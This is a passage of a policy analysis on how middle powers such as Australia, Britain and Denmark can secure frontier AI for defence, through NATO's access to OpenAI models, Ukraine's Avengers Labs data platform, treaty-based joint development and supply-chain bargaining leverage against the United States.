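Security is a reasonable ground for limiting who receives unreleased models. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But testers who use a model remotely do not hold its weights, and the reversal suggests the administration did not consider the risk from British officials very serious.

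### OpenAI's agreement with NATO

On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models, which Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, describes as the company's best. NATO's communications agency, which also bought the Maven system, manages the access. It comes through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders who review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both input and output.

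The token count shows heavy use but is a poor measure of results, since an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) may read the same file repeatedly. The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said studying token use would help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions". This is sensible, because an agency that knows what its work requires can change supplier more easily.

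National agencies obtain access separately, and some have published results. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that France's ANSSI and agencies in Germany and Poland have access. CERT Polska, the Polish cyber response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers checked the findings on real systems and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

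The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. It also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the EU institutions' own response team. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws from that review and confirmed 95 per cent of them. This low rate of false alarms cannot be credited to OpenAI alone, because the reviewers used several companies' models. They examined source code rather than running applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). An attacker might therefore not be able to reach every flaw they found.

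At NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn, from 2 to 6 November, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. The alliance's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs the exercise, and *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as training in offensive operations. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, so some came from outside the alliance.

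The organisers emphasised human oversight, but neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion gives figures on the agents' success rate, their mistakes or how often a person had to step in. Like the AUKUS trials, the exercise shows that allied staff can work with the technology, but not how well it would perform in a real operation.

NATO is the clearest public case of an allied organisation using frontier AI for defence on a large scale. The access covers only cyber work and NATO's own institutions, so a member's navy or intelligence service has to make its own arrangements. Neither account mentions a notice period or a promise of continued supply.

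### When the company and the US government disagree

The US government can block an allied user formally, as it did through the June order, or informally, by making a request that a company is reluctant to refuse. The company can also limit an ally's use itself by forbidding certain applications, raising prices once the customer depends on it, or leaving a country out of a launch. Merchant adds that a shortage of computing power could lead companies to serve larger markets first.

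If the company wants to supply an ally and Washington objects, the ally loses access almost at once, as in June and September. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which was more than the company would allow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. He refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits some domestic surveillance, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

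The government could not simply make Anthropic change its terms, so it punished the company and found other suppliers. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, calling it retaliation. The department did not return to Anthropic after the ruling. By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company and expected to finish that month. An appeal in Washington was still pending.

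The department's move away from Claude took about six months from the supply-chain decision in March, compared with an earlier estimate of at least three. It is an enormous customer that other AI companies were eager to serve. An allied defence ministry has fewer engineers and much less influence over suppliers, so it should probably allow longer.

Disputes can also affect allies that have no part in them. Palantir had moved its American Maven work off Claude months before September. NATO runs its own version of Maven and has not named the models inside it. If Claude had been one of them, NATO's headquarters might have had to retest their planning software because of a dispute between Washington and one of Palantir's suppliers.

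An ally may well sympathise with Anthropic's limits, or want stricter ones. The EU's AI Act would not impose such limits, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European AI company refusing a military use could rely only on its contract. Allied governments therefore need to write the permitted uses into the contract and specify whose law determines what is lawful.

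### Remote access, hosted copies and open-weight models

| | Capability | Secrecy | Risk of cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The newest model the supplier will provide | Questions and documents go to the supplier's computers, or to a data centre it uses | High, and the loss can be immediate |
| Hosted copy | Good when installed, then falls behind without updates | Data can stay inside the government's network | Low for the existing copy, high for new versions |
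| Open-weight model | Behind the best closed models | Data can stay inside the government's network | Very low for a downloaded copy, but developers may stop releasing new models |

Merchant calls transferred weights a "depreciating asset", though their age matters more for some tasks than others. A year-old model can still summarise intelligence reports, but one used for cyber defence may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds. A government that needs a hosted copy for cyber defence should negotiate updates as carefully as the first installation.

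Hosting a model on national territory does not by itself give a government control of it. Australia's planned Top Secret cloud, for instance, relies on Amazon Web Services, and the government would have no other platform at that classification if the relationship broke down. The Australian data centre company NEXTDC has a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI, but the models will run on Microsoft's infrastructure inside an Australian building. Australian law would give the government some means to resist an American order to such a provider, though Merchant warns that the government might not prevail.

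Europe has its own developer, the French company Mistral. In March, Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* said that no benchmark put Mistral's models level with the leading American ones. It also predicted that European governments would ask for local servers and an exit strategy before relying on OpenAI. Both would be worth having even if Mistral never caught up.

Most governments will need a mix of remote access, hosted copies and open-weight models. Looking for flaws in widely used software, as CERT Polska did, requires the best model available and involves few secrets, so remote access suits it well. Planning a military operation requires a hosted copy. An open-weight model is the natural backup for both, provided staff have already tested it on the actual work.

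### Australia's "managed dependence" proposal

Merchant's report, published in August 2026, starts from the view that Australia cannot become self-sufficient in frontier AI and should therefore negotiate the terms of its dependence. The goals it sets are access to the most capable models on equal terms with users in the United States, and a reliable American supply of the computing power Australia needs at home for sensitive work.

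Australia would pursue these through three sets of agreements:

- **With the US government.** The two countries have promised to negotiate a Technology Prosperity Deal, a general agreement on new technologies. It would name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models. It would also stand apart from other negotiations, because Washington suspended its deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues.
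- **With the AI companies.** Memoranda would promise the Australian government the same models as American users, prompt access to new releases, copies on classified networks and no unreasonable limits on use. They would also protect Australian businesses on price and access.
- **With data centre operators.** Australia would offer planning approval and grid connections in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

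The agreements are also meant to make it politically harder for Washington to withdraw access, by publicly committing the two countries' governments and companies to one another. Merchant proposes that Australia strengthen its position by investing in things the United States needs, such as critical minerals.

The United States Studies Centre has separately argued that Australia's first priority should be to influence how Washington shares models with allies. The proposal turns that general aim into terms that officials could negotiate. Expecting equal access is optimistic, however, because even close allies wait longer than American organisations for restricted models.

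### Whether the safeguards would have held in June

If all three sets of agreements had been in place on 12 June, the export exemption would have mattered most, because the order made no exception for any ally. But a technology deal is a political promise, and Washington had already suspended one with Britain. An exemption written into the export regulations, like Australia's for defence trade, would be firmer. Australia's exemption still has a long list of exclusions, however, and the most capable cyber models would be obvious candidates for a similar list.

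An exemption would also have been difficult to apply, because AI companies know roughly where their users are but not which citizenship they hold, as QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains. Most Australians would probably have lost access along with everyone else.

Negotiators would do better to seek advance approval for a list of Australian agencies than a general exemption for Australian citizens, because a government agency with its own account is much easier to recognise. The 26 June arrangement worked because the US government approved organisations by name. If Australia had agreed a similar list in advance, its agencies might have kept their access or regained it within days.

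The memoranda would have helped as little as Anthropic's contracts with its customers did, and Britain's memorandum did not prevent the block in September. Hosting copies on classified networks would have brought almost no advantage over remote access on this occasion. No secure network was likely to have installed and approved a model that was three days old, so Australia would have been running an older one, and remote users could still use Anthropic's older models too. Hosting would matter a great deal if an order covered every American model.

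The data centre commitments would not have helped either, since the order restricted the models, not the computers. The government accepted the political cost of American customers losing both models for at least two weeks, so Australian goodwill seems very unlikely to have stopped it on the first evening. Close ties seem more useful for regaining access, as Britain did in October.

The safeguards would therefore probably have shortened the interruption for a few named agencies but not prevented it. Three days after the order, The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) took a harsher view of negotiated access. It argued that such access is "either available or it is not", rather than declining gradually, so Australia should decide which systems it must control itself and build those at home. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but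 at least Australian* went further, calling for a model that Australia owns and for foreign data centre companies to reserve part of their capacity for the country.

Merchant replies that a domestic model would meet no strategic need, because importing a model is cheaper when access is open and a weaker model is no substitute when access is closed. One proposal would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned AI facilities, while one estimate puts the cost of reaching the frontier at about US$500 billion. The cost argument is strong, but the claim that a weaker model is no substitute goes too far. Such a model could keep a hospital's records system or a military supply office running for 18 days, even if it could not match an attacker's best tools. Australia could get most of that protection from an open-weight model installed and tested in advance, at a small fraction of the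 price of building its own.

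## Cooperation between middle powers on combat data, testing and joint development

Middle powers can share a good deal with one another without US permission. Ukraine lets Britain and Denmark train military AI on footage from its war with Russia. Britain has agreed to exchange findings on AI testing with Canada and Norway, and is developing a fighter aircraft with Italy and Japan under a treaty. These arrangements produce narrower military AI rather than frontier models. The partners set the terms themselves, although many of those terms are only statements of intent.

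### Ukraine's Avengers Labs

Avengers Labs is a Ukrainian government platform for training AI models, mainly for drones, on battlefield images. Its developers also built DELTA, the system Ukrainian units use to share live information about the fighting. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million images, most of them from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more. Each image has labels for the objects in it, such as tanks, artillery, infantry or Shahed attack drones.

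An army at peace has few such pictures because it can photograph its own tanks, but not an enemy crew trying to hide one from a drone. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, gave similar examples in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, including explosions seen through a thermal camera and drones flying under electronic jamming.

Developers send their training code to the platform, which runs it on the data in a secure environment, so they never handle the images themselves. They can then adjust and test the model there. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting.

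The legal basis is a Ukrainian government resolution of 12 March 2026, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. The resolution forbids direct access that would let a user copy or extract the images. Companies must show that they have no links to Russia and are not under sanctions. Their agreements with the ministry must specify where and for how long they may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor them, and who is liable for a breach. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. The resolution also allows foreign defence authorities access under a treaty or an access agreement.

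Ukraine therefore keeps the images, but it is less clear what a partner may do with the finished model. Denmark can train its own models and use the results in defence products. However, the resolution counts AI models developed in the project as military goods, and the ministry needs a permit from Ukraine's export control service to export them. A partner would be wise to settle in writing whether it may take the weights to its own country, retrain them and sell products that contain them.

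In Avengers Labs, the country that owns the data also runs the training. Australia could use the same method to let a Canadian company train a sonar classifier on Australian recordings without releasing them, provided Australia had enough computing power of its own.

The method has drawbacks for the developer. An engineer who cannot look at the images will find it harder to work out why a model keeps mistaking tractors for tanks. The company also has to trust Ukraine with its code. If that code contains American technical data, uploading it is an export to Ukraine, which the Section 126.7 exemption does not cover. A British company that wants to avoid American licensing has to keep such data out of the project from the start.

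### Results so far

The Ukrainian ministry says an automatic detection system trained on the dataset finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, by day and night. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. UNITED24 Media earlier reported roughly 50,000 streams for Vezha, a detection tool within DELTA that is probably the same system.

The 70 per cent figure is more informative than anything the AUKUS partners have published about their algorithms, but it leaves out false alarms. With 100,000 streams a month, even one false alarm per stream would give staff 100,000 false alarms to check each month. The ministry also does not explain how it counted the targets the system missed.

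By late September 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, and forces were using in battle three products tested on it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Three is a modest number, but combat is a harder test than an exercise. British and Danish developers joined too recently to have results.

The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on the data. In one, an operator chooses a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds its own target and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that the decision to engage ultimately lies with the operator. The second use seems to allow a drone to engage without waiting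 for that decision, so Britain and Denmark will need their own rules on how much autonomy to permit.

### What Britain and Denmark agreed

President Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* sets out three areas of work:

- **Governments** will develop models together, create secure routes for data and computing power, and jointly check that the models are reliable.
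- **Companies** will develop and test products for military problems that the two governments have agreed on.
- **Universities** will research autonomy, cyber security, AI assurance and synthetic data.

Under the declaration, Britain and Ukraine each keep sovereignty over their own data and will share results with other allies only if both agree. For example, Britain would need Ukraine's consent to give Canada a jointly developed model. The declaration creates no legally binding obligations.

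In return for access to Avengers Labs, Britain offered Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). The first two pilot projects involve three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders, starting at a British defence site. The other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. It is not obvious that either project needs the five million images of tanks and drones.

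The drone work began a month later. Livingstone reports that on 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source had already said Britain was considering the data for decision support and target identification.

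Denmark signed two documents with Ukraine in November. The first is a letter of intent between the two defence ministers, who plan to share experience, develop AI together and set up a working group, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The second is an agreement between the Ukrainian ministry and the Danish Defence AI Centre that gives Denmark access to Avengers Labs. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) reports that the centre will implement this agreement and invite Danish companies and research institutions to take part. The access agreement is more useful than the letter because it lets Danish engineers start training models whatever happens to the working group.

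Other middle powers could probably follow. The resolution excludes the defence authorities of Russia, countries with seriously weak money-laundering controls, countries under certain EU arms restrictions, and countries on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. None of these exclusions obviously rules out Australia, Canada, Japan or South Korea.

### Testing with Canada and Norway

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes on 13 October 2026, two years after it began. In Oslo on 12 November, Britain and Norway signed a broader statement on AI. The table draws on the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

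| Subject | Britain and Canada | Britain and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Nothing | Look for opportunities to develop, test and adopt military AI together |
| Testing advanced models | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods. Staff exchanges and coordinated tests are only to be explored | Explore sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of advanced AI's abilities and risks |
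| Sensitive information | Better sharing, including through Five Eyes channels | Work through the two countries' cyber security agencies, on cyber matters |
| Standards | Develop compatible standards for AI security | More dialogue on compatible international rules |
| Computing power | Nothing | Explore secure commercial hosting for national computers and public-sector work |

Neither country has a binding obligation to Britain. The Norwegian statement expressly creates no rights or obligations, and makes all cooperation subject to available resources. The Canadian announcement is worded more firmly, with the governments saying they "will" set up regular exchanges, but it includes no budget, deadline or procedure for disputes. Britain would have no legal claim if Canada stopped sending results.

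Only the Norwegian statement deals directly with defence. It brings together Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI and Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which is also the British partner in the new AI programme with the US Defense Department. The taskforce's role in both partnerships could help the three countries adopt compatible data formats. But British staff will have to keep restricted American material out of the Norwegian projects, or Norway will need US permission.

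The Canadian partnership is civilian, but its findings could help military cyber defenders. If testers in Ottawa discover that a new model can break into a common type of network, the armed forces using that network need to know quickly. Canada can send such a warning through Five Eyes channels even if the details are secret. Norway is outside the Five Eyes, so it has to send its warnings another way.

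Sharing results could also help when one country loses access to a model. In September, when the White House stopped American companies from showing their newest models to British testers, a Canadian institute that still had access might have passed on its findings. But it would have needed the company's permission, and Washington could have cut off Canada too. Shared testing methods are less vulnerable to such cutoffs, because a country can also apply them to open-weight models.

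### The Global Combat Air Programme

Britain, Italy and Japan have gone much further by developing a fighter aircraft together under the Global Combat Air Programme, announced in December 2022. They plan to bring the aircraft into service in 2035 to replace the British and Italian Typhoons and the Japanese F-2.

The programme rests on a treaty that the three governments signed in December 2023 and that took effect about a year later. The treaty created an international organisation in Reading, England, with a steering committee of all three governments and an agency that manages the programme. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint company that designs the aircraft. Edgewing is to remain the design authority throughout the aircraft's life, which its owners expect to last beyond 2070. The treaty cannot guarantee funding, because each country still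 approves its own budget, but it gives each government a formal say when plans change.

All three countries had reasons to want control over later changes. When Japan developed the F-2 from the American F-16 in the late 1980s, the United States withheld the flight-control source code, and Japanese engineers had to write their own. Japan therefore made freedom to modify the new fighter one of its main requirements. Britain and Italy fly the F-35, whose software upgrades depend on an American-led programme. Britain has been waiting years for that programme to make some British missiles work on the aircraft, and it also sought "freedom of action" with the new fighter.

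The right to modify an aircraft is of little use to a country that doesn't know how. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained publicly that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with its two partners. A treaty organisation gives the partners a forum for such disputes, but it does not make companies willing to share their best work.

Exports have been difficult too, because a sale can depend on the consent of every country that supplied technology. Germany, for example, held up a British sale of Typhoons to Saudi Arabia for years. Japan's old rules would have prevented it from selling the new fighter to other countries. In March 2024 its cabinet agreed to allow such sales, provided that the buyer had a defence-transfer agreement with Japan and was not at war, and that the cabinet approved each sale. Japan has since relaxed its arms-export rules more generally.

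The same issues would arise with AI software. Suppose that in 2040 Japan wants the fighter to recognise a new type of warship. To make the change on its own, Japan would need the weights of the recognition model, the tools for retraining it, and a way to check that the new version still recognises everything the old one did. The check would require test data from Britain and Italy as well as Japan's own. If the contract promised only the source code, Japan could not do the work properly.

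Japan would also need to change the recognition model without altering the flight controls, or each update might require new safety approval for the aircraft. If each country retrained its own copy, a Japanese and an Italian fighter could eventually identify the same ship differently. The partners could limit this by agreeing that every national version must pass a test on the same set of images.

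The timetable is the part of the fighter programme least worth copying for AI. The treaty took a year to enter into force and the aircraft will take more than a decade to develop. AI companies will have replaced their models many times by then. An AI treaty would do better to set out the rights to data, weights and retraining, and leave the choice of model to a body that can change it within weeks.

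### American technology inside the projects

Cooperation between middle powers still involves American suppliers. Ukrainian developers built Avengers Labs, but its sister platform, which trains AI to intercept drones, uses software from the American company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, signed a partnership with Palantir in September 2025. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* says the partnership will help British forces make decisions faster and improve targeting.

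American parts in the new fighter could bring it under the ITAR. A ban on new chips would slow an AI project over several years, but losing a cloud service or a remote model would disrupt it much sooner.

An order like that of June 2026 would not stop the detectors from Avengers Labs, because they are narrow models that can run on the drone itself. Middle powers are therefore most independent in applications like this, which need little frontier AI.

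### Small budgets

Governments have announced only small sums for this kind of AI work. In March 2026 Britain set aside £500,000 for a centre of AI expertise inside Ukraine's defence ministry (UK government, 2026). That would pay for a few specialists for perhaps two years, which is useful for advice and planning but far less than middle powers would have to pool to train a frontier model.

Avengers Labs shows that partners can achieve a lot on a modest budget when one of them already has the data. Ukraine gathered its images while fighting a war, and Britain and Denmark can use them without building a collection of their own. But the partners will need to spend considerably more to turn trained models into equipment for whole armies, and none of the August, October or November agreements commits them to that spending.

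### Whether Ukrainian data fits other wars

The images suit some partners much better than others. Denmark and Norway would most likely face Russian forces, so images of Russian equipment are relevant to them, though a model trained mainly on images of Ukrainian fields may do worse in Arctic snow. Australia and Japan worry more about ships, submarines and aircraft across large stretches of ocean. Five million frames from a land war would teach a model very little about those, although the images of Shahed drones might help with air defence.

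Even in Europe, a model trained on combat data can make mistakes. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a tank's type does not show which side it belongs to. Both armies also keep changing their camouflage and tactics. Ukraine adds new images in response, but partners receive them late. A model that Denmark installed on its drones in 2026 would need retraining to remain useful in 2028.

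Each partner can find out fairly cheaply whether the data helps by collecting a few thousand images from the places where it expects to fight, keeping them out of training, and comparing how models perform on them before and after training in Avengers Labs. Norway could do this during a winter exercise. Australia would probably learn that it needs to build a maritime dataset with the navies of Japan and other countries in the region, using the Ukrainian platform's access rules as a guide.

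## What bargaining power middle powers have

American AI companies and the US armed forces depend on middle powers for chipmaking machines, memory chips, minerals, building sites and bases. Withholding most of these would take effect slowly and hurt the country that did it. This leverage is therefore more useful for negotiating lasting terms of access to frontier AI than for reversing a sudden order like the one in June 2026.

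### What middle powers could withhold

The timings below are rough estimates and assume that the United States has ordinary stocks.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | How soon the United States would feel it | Main cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and materials | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Months for chemicals and spare parts, a year or more for new machines | Lost sales, and possibly the loss of American parts |
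| Memory chips and processors | South Korea, Taiwan | Weeks | Lost exports, and a quarrel with the country that helps defend them |
| Minerals | Australia, Canada | Months for existing supplies, years for planned mines | Lost American investment |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, the Gulf states | Years for new sites, at once for existing ones | Less computing power at home |
| Military bases and geography | Japan, Germany, Britain, Australia, South Korea, Denmark | Days to months | Weaker defence |
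| Specialist defence products | Australia, among others | At the next delivery or repair | Lost reputation as a supplier |
| Large markets | The European Union, Japan, India | Months | Higher prices and fewer services |

Chipmaking is the strongest of these because some of its suppliers have no substitute. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines' mirrors come from Germany, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use with them. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing factories would keep running, and the shortage would appear only when new ones failed to open. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would work faster. But most of the factories that make processors for American AI companies are in Taiwan, so the Dutch government would have to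 hurt Taiwan to pressure the United States. ASML's machines also contain a light source made in San Diego, which the United States could withhold in return.

South Korea could act faster, because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors, and Nvidia cannot ship its processors without it. South Korea also relies on American troops, and its relations with Washington are already poor.

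Minerals give Australia and Canada a different kind of leverage. China processes most of the world's rare earths, and when it began to require export licences for some of them in 2025, carmakers stopped production lines within weeks. Australia's share is far too small to cause that kind of disruption. The United States values Australia as an alternative to China, so Australia's bargaining power comes from offering to supply more, whereas refusing to supply would mostly help China.

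Hosting data centres gives a country less bargaining power than it appears to. A country can refuse planning permission for a new site, but the company can usually build somewhere else. Cutting the power to an existing data centre would also disconnect local hospitals and banks, and no company would build in that country again. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who favours closer ties with American AI companies, concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy".

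Turkey used access to bases as leverage in the 1970s. After the US Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in February 1975, Turkey suspended American operations at most of the bases on its territory that July. Congress eased the embargo in October but did not end it until 1978. An ally that waited three years for frontier AI would miss many generations of models. Japan or South Korea would also lose some of its own protection by restricting US bases.

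Specialist products are the newest source of leverage. Lowy Institute's *Drones give Australia a stronger hand in AUKUS* reports that the Melbourne company C2 Robotics had delivered its first Speartooth undersea drones to the US Navy by October 2026 and had sold millions of dollars' worth of maritime drones to Germany. Another Australian company, Ocius, is due to test its Bluebottle drone boat for Japan's navy in the first half of 2027, and Australia has agreed to supply Bluebottles to Fiji. The article argues that such sales make the relationship with the United States more reciprocal. The sales help a little, but a first shipment is easy to replace. Australia would gain significant leverage only if the US Navy built its plans around Speartooth and had no American equivalent. Australia also still depends on the United States for its submarines. Ukraine has a comparable asset in its combat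 data, which is harder to replace.

A government that controls access to a large market can threaten American companies' revenue. The EU can do this through its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to restrict services, public contracts and intellectual property rights. The procedure is slow because the European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about two months to decide. The law also applies only when a foreign government restricts trade or investment to change an EU policy. Washington gave a security reason for the June order and made no demands of Europe, so the law would probably not have applied.

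Chatham House advises middle powers to audit their supply chains, concentrate investment in one or two specialist niches, and trade those for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. It also recommends giving governments the authority to block foreign takeovers of strategically important AI companies. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 and Japan's SoftBank buy the chip designer Arm in 2016, so it has much less say over either company than it might have had.

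### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of a middle power's bargaining assets depends on how badly it needs the best models. In an October 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe four possible worlds that differ in the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium".

The study describes Chokepoint World as the future expected by people who believe artificial general intelligence is imminent. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The leading developers find ways to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap between American and Chinese systems widens. National security agencies then push to limit who may use the best models, while allies lobby for access, at least for their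 government agencies. The study advises some middle powers in this world to find a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

For the other three worlds, the table's conditions and policies are inferred from the two variables and the study's scenario names.

| Scenario | Speed of progress | Gap | Policy that suits it |
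|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States needs, and exchange it for access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Meet the security standards for a better tier, since there is time to qualify |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise government, industry and armed forces quickly around models that anyone can get |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use cheap models widely and specialise in applications |

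According to the study, the variables are connected, because spending heavily on computing power may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one scenario to another. Supply chain leverage is useful in almost all of the scenarios, so it is a fairly safe investment, but it takes a long time to build. The study traces Taiwan's position in semiconductors to investments in the early 1980s.

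Two of the four policies assume that cheap models are good enough. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that they suffice for the overwhelming majority of uses, and recommends that Britain and Canada build narrower applications into their economies and armed forces instead of trying to match the superpowers. Leicht and Ball also think adapting AI is the race that middle powers can win, but they want to adapt frontier AI, so their strategy depends more on access. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects this access to become scarce and selective. He argues that planning around good-enough models assumes defenders will get important capabilities before attackers do.

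The British figures on mock break-ins and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* point to fast progress and a gap of months. Caffarra (2026) says in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that open-weight models have since narrowed the gap significantly, and that companies in Europe and the United States have begun to adopt them widely.

A gap of that size matters much less for office work than for cyber defence. A defence ministry can therefore be in Transform or Die for its logistics and close to Chokepoint World for its networks, and it should use its bargaining power on the networks. The June order, which restricted access for 18 days, also suggests that Washington can impose restrictions with a lead of only months.

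### When a threat would deter a cut-off

A threat to withhold supplies works only if its expected harm to the United States is greater than what the United States would gain from a cut-off, and if the country making the threat has a reason to carry it out.

Suppose an American order cuts off all foreign users from frontier AI, as in June, and that each supplier of a chip component would lose $12 billion over one year without access. The dollar figure is invented for illustration.

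| | One supplier acts alone | Three suppliers act together |
|---|---|---|
| What the cut-off is worth to the United States | 10 | 10 |
| US loss if the supplies stop | 8 | 30 |
| Chance, as Washington sees it, that they will stop | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected US loss** | **4** | **15** |
| Each supplier's loss from the cut-off | 12 | 12 |
| Chance that withholding supplies restores access | 40% | 60% |
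| **Each supplier's expected gain from withholding** | **4.8** | **7.2** |
| Each supplier's cost of withholding | 6 | 4 |

A single supplier meets neither condition. The United States expects to lose 4 and gain 10, so it goes ahead. The supplier would lose 6 for an expected gain of 4.8, so its threat is a bluff, and American officials can work this out.

Acting together, the three suppliers succeed on both counts. The US loss rises from 8 to 30 because American companies have no other supplier. Each supplier's own loss falls from 6 to 4 because its customers cannot switch permanently to the other two. Washington now expects to lose 15 in exchange for a gain of 10.

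The coalition is fragile, however, because Washington could break it up with a small concession, an exemption for one country. If one member accepts a private exemption and resumes sales, the US loss falls from 30 to 14. Washington's expected loss is then only 7, and the cut-off is worthwhile again unless Washington thinks the other two are more than 71 per cent likely to act.

Retaliation can have the same effect. If the United States imposed tariffs that cost each member 5, each would lose 9 by withholding, for an expected gain of 7.2, and the threat would no longer be credible. If the tariffs hit only one member, the other two could keep it in the group by paying it 0.9 each to cover its net loss, and would still come out ahead. A coalition therefore needs to agree on compensation before a crisis, which is harder than negotiating a joint statement.

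How much the United States values the cut-off matters most and is the hardest figure for an ally to know. If American officials believed that a model could break into the country's own power grid, they might value the cut-off at 40, and even a guaranteed loss of 30 would not stop them. Supply threats also take effect slowly. The June controls ended before a halt in machine deliveries would have closed a single production line. Such threats are more likely to deter a lasting policy of keeping allies a tier below American users, because Washington would have time to weigh that policy against the damage from lost supplies.

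### Integration with American companies

Leicht proposes making the two sides need each other so much that neither wants to leave. He sets out this case in his essay "Alliance Engine", which Caffarra (2026) summarises and attacks in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Leicht was once sceptical of "industrial AI", the use of AI in manufacturing and engineering, but now sees it as Europe's best contribution. American companies would supply the models, and European manufacturers their data and expertise. Governments would subsidise joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Leicht expects allies that provide manufacturing capacity to share in the growth and gain leverage over the American AI industry.

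In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht described the aim as "broad, alliance-wide supply-chain integration", in which middle powers and the United States each do what they are good at. This is attractive for defence because it would give Washington a reason to maintain its allies' access to American AI. If a German factory used an American model to make armoured vehicles for several NATO armies, cutting the factory off would delay the allies' vehicles, and possibly Washington's own orders.

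Caffarra, a competition economist, calls this vassalage. She argues that after the deal, profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on each side's alternatives. Once a factory runs on one company's model and computers, it has no quick alternative, while the AI company has many other customers. To be useful, the model would also need to take in the factory's designs, prices, contracts and correspondence. Caffarra does not believe a contract could keep the terms fair for long, and cites Europe's experience with app stores, where two American companies set the terms for millions of apps.

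This is persuasive on bargaining between companies, and what happened in June is a further reason to doubt Leicht's plan. The government acted despite the losses to Anthropic's American customers. Mutual dependence gives an AI company good reason to keep supplying an ally, but the company does not make the final decision.

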